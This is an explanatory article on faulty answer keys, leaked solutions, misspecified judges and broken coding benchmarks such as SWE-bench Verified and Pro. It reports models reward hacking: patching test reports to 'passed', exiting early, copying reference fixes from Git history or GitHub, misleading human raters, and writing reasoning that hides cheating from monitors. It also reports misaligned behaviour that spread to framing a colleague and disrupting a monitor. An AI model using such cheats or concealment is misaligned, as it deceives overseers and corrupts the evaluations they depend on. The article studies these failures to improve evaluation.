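Anthropic found a real case with these two numbers while training Claude Opus 4.6. The problem asked for the area of a triangle, S. The model reached −½S = −12 and correctly concluded that S = 24. It then wrote that the answer was 48, corrected itself, and wrote 48 again. "I keep writing 48 by accident", it wrote. After several more rounds, in which it attributed the error to a demon and its possessed fingers, it worked out 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

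Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with a wrong answer key. In this case, training had given a higher reward for 48. Anthropic also found that an internal feature promoting the output "48" was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer, which competed with its correct reasoning.

Answer thrashing is rare. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put it at around 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less than for Opus 4.6, which implies roughly 0.03% for the older model. The 0.5% figure in the Opus 4.6 system card measures how often a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in training, including in many transcripts without thrashing. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, though it sometimes gave up and returned a placeholder such as an empty list.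 Anthropic did not see such behaviour in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic now thinks that memorising any sequence can cause thrashing, because Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, where there is no answer key to be wrong. A wrong answer key is still the best explanation for the triangle problem, because Anthropic could check what training had rewarded.

Wrong keys can be common even if thrashing is rare, because a model thrashes only if it has learned the wrong answer and can still work out the right one. If it never hits on the wrong answer, or accepts it readily, the transcript looks normal. Published data sets have error rates far above 0.03%. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query.

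### A leaked solution

Even with a correct answer key, a task's scores are unreliable if the model can read the solution. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a series of training experiments on a smaller model. The agent studies the results of each version, proposes changes and recommends which version to keep, while people approve the training runs and confirm the choice. In one series, a nine-billion-parameter model learned to fix bugs in software projects. The validation score was the percentage of attempts that passed hidden tests, with eight attempts at each of 77 tasks.

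The first trained version scored 48.80. But the project folders still contained their Git history, a record of past changes that included the reference repairs, and the model had found these repairs with the commands "git show" and "git log". Without access to this history, the same version scored 31.04.

| Version | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.19 |
| Version 1, history readable | 48.80 |
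| Version 1, history closed | 31.04 |
| Version 3 | 33.33 |
| Best version by human engineers | 33.77 |
| Version 8, the final one | 38.16 |

Training appeared to raise the score by 18.6 points, but 17.8 of those came from the leak. The remaining 0.85 points amount to about five more successes in 616 attempts, which could easily be chance.

An automated search that selects only by score keeps the highest-scoring version and builds on it. Here it would have kept version 1, a model barely better than the untrained one. If someone had later closed the leak without retesting version 1, every later version would have appeared worse than version 1, including version 8, which scored 10.6 points below version 1's inflated score. If the leak had stayed open, the search would have favoured whichever version was best at finding repairs in the history.

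Chen and colleagues did not run such a search with the leak open, so this is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is simple enough to trust. Their system caught the leak because it also examined the model's behaviour, and detected the unusual Git commands and a sudden increase in response length. This happened before anyone had built on version 1, so the problem took little work to fix.

The same project had a fault that pushed scores down. In a series on programming contests, the model got no reward unless it finished its reasoning and presented its code in a set format. Of 700 sampled answers, 56% never finished the reasoning, mostly because they hit a limit of 20,480 tokens. Many apparent programming failures were therefore answers that had been cut off. The team raised the limit to at least 32,768 tokens before changing the reward.

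### A judge that never saw the story

Cutting off the text a model reads can do even more damage, and it may have produced a well-known result in AI safety. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's judgments or from a model that imitates them. The paper reported that RLHF made models more persuasive but not more accurate. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming tasks.

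In the story task, the model reads a long story and a question with two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. A reward model scores the argument. A second team reran the training to build on this work. Its models ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before reinforcement learning chose B in 88.5% of cases. The team found this suspicious and read the code.

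*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports two faults in the training setup. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could score only how convincing the argument sounded. The model being trained saw only the opening of each story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. In most cases, then, the model could only guess and make up a convincing justification, and the reward model could not detect this.

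The second team gave the full story to both models. It replaced Llama 2, which could not read texts that long, with Llama 3.1. It also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the judge's instructions.

| Set-up | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rises | Falls slightly, to about 50% |
| New model and prompts, story still missing or cut | No longer rises while accuracy falls | Little better than chance |
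| New model and prompts, full story | Rises | Rises from 49% to 72% |

The missing text clearly explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, since restoring it raised accuracy from around chance to 72%. It is less clear that the missing text explains the reward hacking. ICLR Blogposts attributes the hacking entirely to the two faults, but in the middle row the hacking disappeared while both faults were still in place, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. The original result is fragile in either case, but the two faults may not fully explain it.

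Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information to match real evaluators, who do not have time to check a long article. They had neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. They also pointed out that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

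This is a reasonable defence of the judge, although the original paper didn't mention the choice. If the choice was deliberate, the reward was misspecified but had no bug. It is a weak defence of the shortened stories, because the fact that a hurried evaluator might skip the article is no reason to hide it from the model that has to answer the question. An honest answer was impossible for most of the training examples, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when honesty is possible.

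Some of the original claim survives. The second team did not repeat the experiment with people and reran only one of the two versions of the story task. It found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but did not retrain a model with the full text. The human results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where people had three to ten minutes to judge an answer, still show that these models misled people more after training. The critics also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products, but they doubt that ordinary RLHF with paid annotators produces as large an effect as reported.

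### Random rewards that raised scores

Some models improve even when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500. With correct rewards, its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points. When every answer had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points, from about 49% to 71%. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by about 24 points. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

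Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the advantages of good and bad answers should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops a token's probability from moving too far in one step. If the limit is 20%, then once a token's probability has risen by more than that, above-average rewards no longer push it up, but below-average ones still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only above-average rewards still change it, by pushing it up. Clipping therefore tends to pull a token's probability back towards its old value.

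Clipping has a lopsided effect on tokens that already have a high probability. If a token's probability rises from 10% to above 12%, clipping pulls it back down. A token at 90% cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 108%, so clipping can only pull it up. Over many steps, the model does more of what it already usually did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually reasoned by writing code without running it, which happened to work well. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that accuracy rose with it.

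*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on Qwen and its absence on Llama, but attributes the gain to contamination of Qwen's training data with test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that only correct rewards gave steady gains on a new test that Qwen could not have seen. The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

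The starting score may have been too low as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, measured their gains against incorrect baselines. A model that answers in the wrong format, or gets a poorly chosen prompt, can score far below its real ability. Part of the apparent improvement in mathematics then comes from the model learning how to present its answers.

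The effect of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly makes the model's choices less varied and does not supply a useful learning signal. It also reports that the problems it used for training do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses one concern about contamination, but a model trained on new problems can still remember the test problems.

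A newer experiment supports the view that random rewards bring out abilities that a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics questions with strings of random tokens and decided the rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction alone can prompt the model to behave as if it were solving a problem, and some of the random updates then strengthen that behaviour. Two versions of a model also responded differently to identical attempts and rewards.

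These explanations can all be partly true, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whatever the explanation, a large gain on MATH-500 with this model is not good evidence that the reward was right, since random rewards can produce most of that gain. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, although not always this one.

Random rewards are also a poor substitute for real mistakes in an answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined research that had reported good results from training on entirely wrong answers, and found that many of those answers were right. After they rechecked the data and removed the correct answers, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Real human errors in database tasks reduced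 performance by 5–12%. Training algorithms meant to tolerate such errors did no better than basic GRPO.

Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes. By the arithmetic of the triangle example, these are the wrong answers the model is most likely to produce and learn. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss also grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

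### Why an exploitable error does more harm

Random errors do less harm than exploitable ones because no single habit can repeatedly earn the undeserved reward. If an answer key wrongly lists "48" for one problem, writing "48" earns nothing on the next. But if a model can read leaked solutions, the habit of looking for them earns reward on every task with the same leak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the tasks in a training run have a readable solution and that the model solves 30% of all tasks honestly. If looking for the solution carries no penalty, looking raises the success rate on the leaky tasks from 30% to 100%, which adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the average reward. Under the formula from the GPT-2 example, with β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of looking by exp(0.07/0.05), or about four. Because the model cannot tell in advance which tasks are leaky, it learns to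 look on all of them, including the 90% that have no readable solution.

In controlled experiments on the arithmetic tasks where a grader passed any answer containing "python", the damage from a planted fault depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it. The model never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time, because the reward was too low. A model may also fail to discover a trick that it almost never tries at the start of training.

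Models can also learn to exploit ordinary graders. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the outputs of the model trained with it became just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### From faulty coding tasks to wider misbehaviour

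Faulty tasks can harm a model's ability at the task and, more worryingly, its behavior elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reported that models that learned to cheat on faulty coding tasks also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic first told models about certain cheats, either in their prompts or by training them on invented documents that described the cheats. It then trained the models on coding tasks from its own production training that were open to these cheats. A program could stop with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a file that changed the test report to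 "passed". Anthropic then gave the models six tests of misaligned behaviour. In these experiments, the documents alone did not make the models misbehave, and the misbehaviour appeared after they had learned to cheat in training.

In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing the cheats and chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt told them not to. When only the documents described the cheats, just the two Olmo models did.

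| Olmo model trained on documents | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7 billion parameters, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32 billion parameters, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32 billion parameters, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the wider misbehaviour came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague. The larger Olmo model's overall misalignment score was clearly higher than that of a copy trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The comparison was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because its copy without cheats had also become slightly more misaligned. Two of the four models also became more misaligned from the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. In a further set-up that combined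 the documents with the prompt, the largest model became less misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. This would help to explain why an exploitable fault can have effects that random errors do not, because a coin toss or a wrong answer key does not reward anything that looks like cheating. It might also explain the weaker results with open models, which may have a less definite self-concept or may not class these tricks as wrong. The researchers have not tested these ideas. They also note that with only three cheats to learn, their models could simply memorise them.

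Both studies told the models about the cheats beforehand, so they are evidence about what happens after a model learns to cheat, not about how often it would discover cheating by itself. Anthropic's result comes from real training tasks, which makes it more relevant to commercial models, but outsiders cannot examine those tasks or the model. Outsiders can inspect the replication, and it gives good reason to expect misbehaviour to spread to some extent, though not reliably or uniformly.

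The replication also found that with a stronger KL penalty, the Olmo models still cheated but more often wrote reasoning that made it look as if they were solving the problem. This makes cheating harder to detect by monitoring a model's reasoning, and it happened even though no grader had penalised the models for admitting that they cheated. The researchers compared only a few runs, so the penalty may not be the cause.

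Cheating can also spread to other tasks and models. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four deliberately flawed training set-ups, including one where models graded their own answers and were rarely audited. Learning one exploit helped models find others, and models trained on a cheater's outputs cheated more. Very few examples of cheating may be enough to teach it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers fine-tuned six models on transcripts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the transcripts in which cheating had earned the reward prevented this.

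## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: coding tests with broken tasks

Faulty tasks also appear in the tests that developers use to compare finished models. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software problems, and its two successors. OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026 it abandoned that benchmark because many of the tasks were broken, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation for much the same reason.

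### How a software fix becomes a test

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a problem that programmers had already solved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone had reported a bug or asked for a feature on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone else had submitted a change that dealt with it, along with tests to confirm the change worked. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

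A program then grades the patch with tests that the model never sees. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. The others, called regression tests, pass before and after the fix and show whether the patch broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

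This method takes little effort because the tests already exist, and the tasks come from real programming work. But the programmers who wrote the tests wanted to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asks why a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires the software to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact words that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model can't read. The test served its original purpose, but it has a bug as a grader because it can reject a patch that solves the reported problem, which is what the benchmark's builders wanted to measure.

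OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Overall, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best score with GPT-4o was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the faulty tasks had probably been lowering scores.

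### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, so it picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

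| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check work that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and the task is to make its diagrams show the types of variables. The original fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the hidden test file imports by name, but the name isn't in the task description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with that exact name, the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

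The tests for sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task description doesn't ask for. The task is to fix a function in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p but misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The programmer who fixed this bug also addressed two other reports in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

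### A ceiling near 84%

If the 82 flawed tasks reject every correct solution and the other 418 are sound, a model that solves every sound task scores 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. The leading model seemed to have 19.1 points left to gain, but better programming could add only 2.7.

The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) checked all 500. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, which would put the ceiling at about 77%.

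But a model can pass a flawed task, for instance by happening to choose the right function name. The 30 best public entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, against 88% of the others. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The record score of 80.9% is therefore consistent with different results on the 418 sound tasks. If the model passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, it solved only 373 of the sound ones, or 89%. If it passed none of the flawed tasks, it solved 97% of the sound ones.

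A patch rejected by a flawed test may still be wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu also regraded old patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 remove the unstated requirements from the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Some passed only because the tests had become weaker. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. That is an upper limit, but even a fraction of that gain would matter because the record had moved by 30 tasks in six months.

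### When a flawed task tests memory

A model can pass an almost impossible task if it has memorized the answer. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that a parameter with that name might have been added to Django around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes.

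Contamination of the training data with test material can raise a score on any task, but it matters most on flawed tasks, which programming skill alone is not enough to solve. For example, two models might each solve 95% of the sound tasks, or 397 of 418. One was not trained on the original fixes and fails every flawed task, so it scores 79.4%. The other also passes 31 flawed tasks by using missing details it memorized in training, so it scores 85.6%. Their programming skill is equal, but their scores differ by 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

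To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from only the task's identifier. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. It published examples but not the share of tasks each model could reproduce material from, so the effect on scores is unknown.

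### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. The data company Scale AI had designed SWE-bench Pro to limit contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public tasks come from projects whose licences make companies less likely to train on the code. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task so that the model had enough information to reproduce the fix. The top models at first scored around 23%. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

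The first objection came the next day in a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which described an audit of 100 random tasks and reported that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. Another task had a test that required a wrong answer. The programmers of the original project had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark kept their test even though they later corrected the mistake. The audit used Claude to analyse the tasks, so its overall counts are less reliable than counts from a review by engineers, but the second example is clearly a logic error.

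In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solution from a project's history, the same kind of leak as in the EvoTrainer experiment.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents built on Codex then ran the tests and inspected the code for each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the same 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about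 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its advice. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but did not name a replacement.

These percentages count the 445 tasks that passed the filter as sound, although neither group reviewed them. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later provided a rough check in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They went through the whole benchmark for Scale AI and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This share is far higher than OpenAI's estimate, but it includes 247 tasks that mainly had faults in the grading software or its environment and 21 with miscellaneous problems. The other 212 tasks (29% of the benchmark) had faulty descriptions or tests. In 141 of them, the tests required something that the description did not state.

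### What a score of 80.3% can mean

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed none of them could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of them. The more broken tasks it passed, the lower its pass rate on the sound ones.

| Share of broken tasks passed | Share of sound tasks solved, for a total score of 80.3% |
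|---|---|
| 34% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 100% | 72% |

Many of these passes probably came from lenient tests. The engineers chose lenient tests more often than any other fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent pipeline did so for 4.1%. A pass on such a task may be deserved, because lenient tests accept correct patches as well as incomplete ones. Without these tasks, the engineers' count of faulty tasks is 24.7% of the benchmark, and most of those have faults that cause correct work to fail. That would put the ceiling at 75.3%, still five points below the best score.

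To get past that ceiling, a model has to guess what the tests require, remember it or look it up. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a drop of 114, or 16% of the benchmark. Memorisation probably played a part as well. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI attached a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score when it launched the model in April 2026.

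The repaired version has 642 tasks and gives models no access to GitHub. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The repairs removed 89 tasks and clarified many others, so these scores can't be compared directly with 80.3%. The scores still suggest that few of the strongest models' failures on the old version came from a lack of programming skill.

### Wrong patches that pass

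OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for its first audit because a model had failed them. This is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it misses most tests that accept wrong ones, because those tasks tend to look solved. The audit therefore could not measure how much false passes had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, although it could show that some models' scores were too low.

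Other researchers have looked directly for wrong patches that pass the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added new tests to the benchmark. Some run code that the original tests never reach, and others target plausible but wrong patches that the researchers generated to pass the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

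New tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to details of the original fix. The true rate of false passes is therefore uncertain. If 7.8% of the best model's passes were wrong, its score of 80.9% would fall to about 75%, and if 20% were wrong, it would fall to about 65%. False passes raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, so a score can look reasonable while many individual grades are wrong.

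A patch can also pass the tests and solve the problem but still be unusable. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across five models, the average score based on the maintainers' decisions was 24 points lower than the automated grader's.

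Some of the rejected patches were false passes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which the hidden tests were not meant to check. For anyone who wants code that a project would accept, that part of the gap is misspecification, and better tests of the same kind would not remove it. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model tested also dates from September 2025.

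METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found valid ones for only one task. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% was much higher, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was small, and the older models it used failed many tasks through their own mistakes.

### Why broken tasks matter more as models improve

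A flawed task that rejects every correct solution fails weak and strong models alike. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so the flawed ones make up a growing share of their failures. If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are 16.4% of the benchmark, their share of a model's failures is 16.4% divided by the model's failure rate.

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Score | Failure rate | Largest share of failures due to the 82 flawed tasks |
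|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 33.2% | 66.8% | 25% |
| Best score six months before the audit | 74.9% | 25.1% | 65% |
| Best score at the time of the audit | 80.9% | 19.1% | 86% |

An engineer who checked a random GPT-4o failure would usually have found a mistake by the model. By 2026, the same check could have turned up a faulty task most of the time. The actual shares of failures on faulty tasks are somewhat lower, because models do pass some of these tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's results fit this pattern. Their judges, who had not seen how the entries performed, flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% solved.

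Physics benchmarks have the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent errors on six of them. Only 19 of the 308 errors were the model's own, and the rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. The two scores cover different sets of questions, though, because the reviewers kept only 116 of the original 202.

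When the strongest models are tested, apparent mistakes can turn out to be errors in the specialists' own answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. The researchers went back to the experts who had supplied these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

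Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. The bias is probably small in this case, because Astra could have received undeserved credit only by producing the same wrong number as the expert, which is unlikely unless both made the same mistake. Undeserved credit is more likely with hidden software tests, because many different wrong patches can pass a lenient test.

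### Decisions that rest on the scores

OpenAI uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. In 2024 SWE-bench was one of several tests it used to track whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. False fails are the more dangerous error for this purpose, because they make a model look less capable than it is. For example, if a release threshold on SWE-bench Verified were 90%, a model could solve every sound task and still fall short. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI wrote that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety and distort research priorities. Neither of its audits names a model whose release or safeguards depended on a faulty score.

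False passes and contamination are a bigger risk for companies that buy AI tools, because they make a model look better than it is. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The choice of benchmark can also change which product looks best. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its ranking, Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

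Researchers can correct some of the old scores on SWE-bench Verified by regrading the many patches that are public, as Aggarwal and Hu did. For SWE-bench Pro, Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the overall finding of its audit but not its verdict on each task, so other developers could not use the audit to recalculate their own results.

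## METR's time horizon: a fitting error in a measure of AI capability

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it calculates its time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI capability. The mistake had inflated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model at the time, by about a fifth. A mistake in calculating a score is easier to fix than broken benchmark tasks if the results still exist, because nobody has to repair the tasks and grade the models again.

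### Task length as a measure of ability

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The version in use in early 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and averages their successful times. Where it has no such times, it estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

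METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts results, explains that models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, though people often read it that way. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

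To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

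For the 80% horizon, the part in brackets is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Both horizons depend on the same two fitted numbers, so an error in the slope can distort both.

### A penalty on steep curves

METR meant to choose the values of *h* and β that made the observed passes and fails most probable. Until 3 March, its program instead maximised

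10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the observed results, and the weights stop groups of similar tasks from counting too much. The second term penalises steep curves. It pulled every slope towards zero, the value at which task length would make no difference to success. METR describes this penalty as a mistake and sees no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, though statisticians often add a similar penalty deliberately (regularisation) to stop a curve from following noise.

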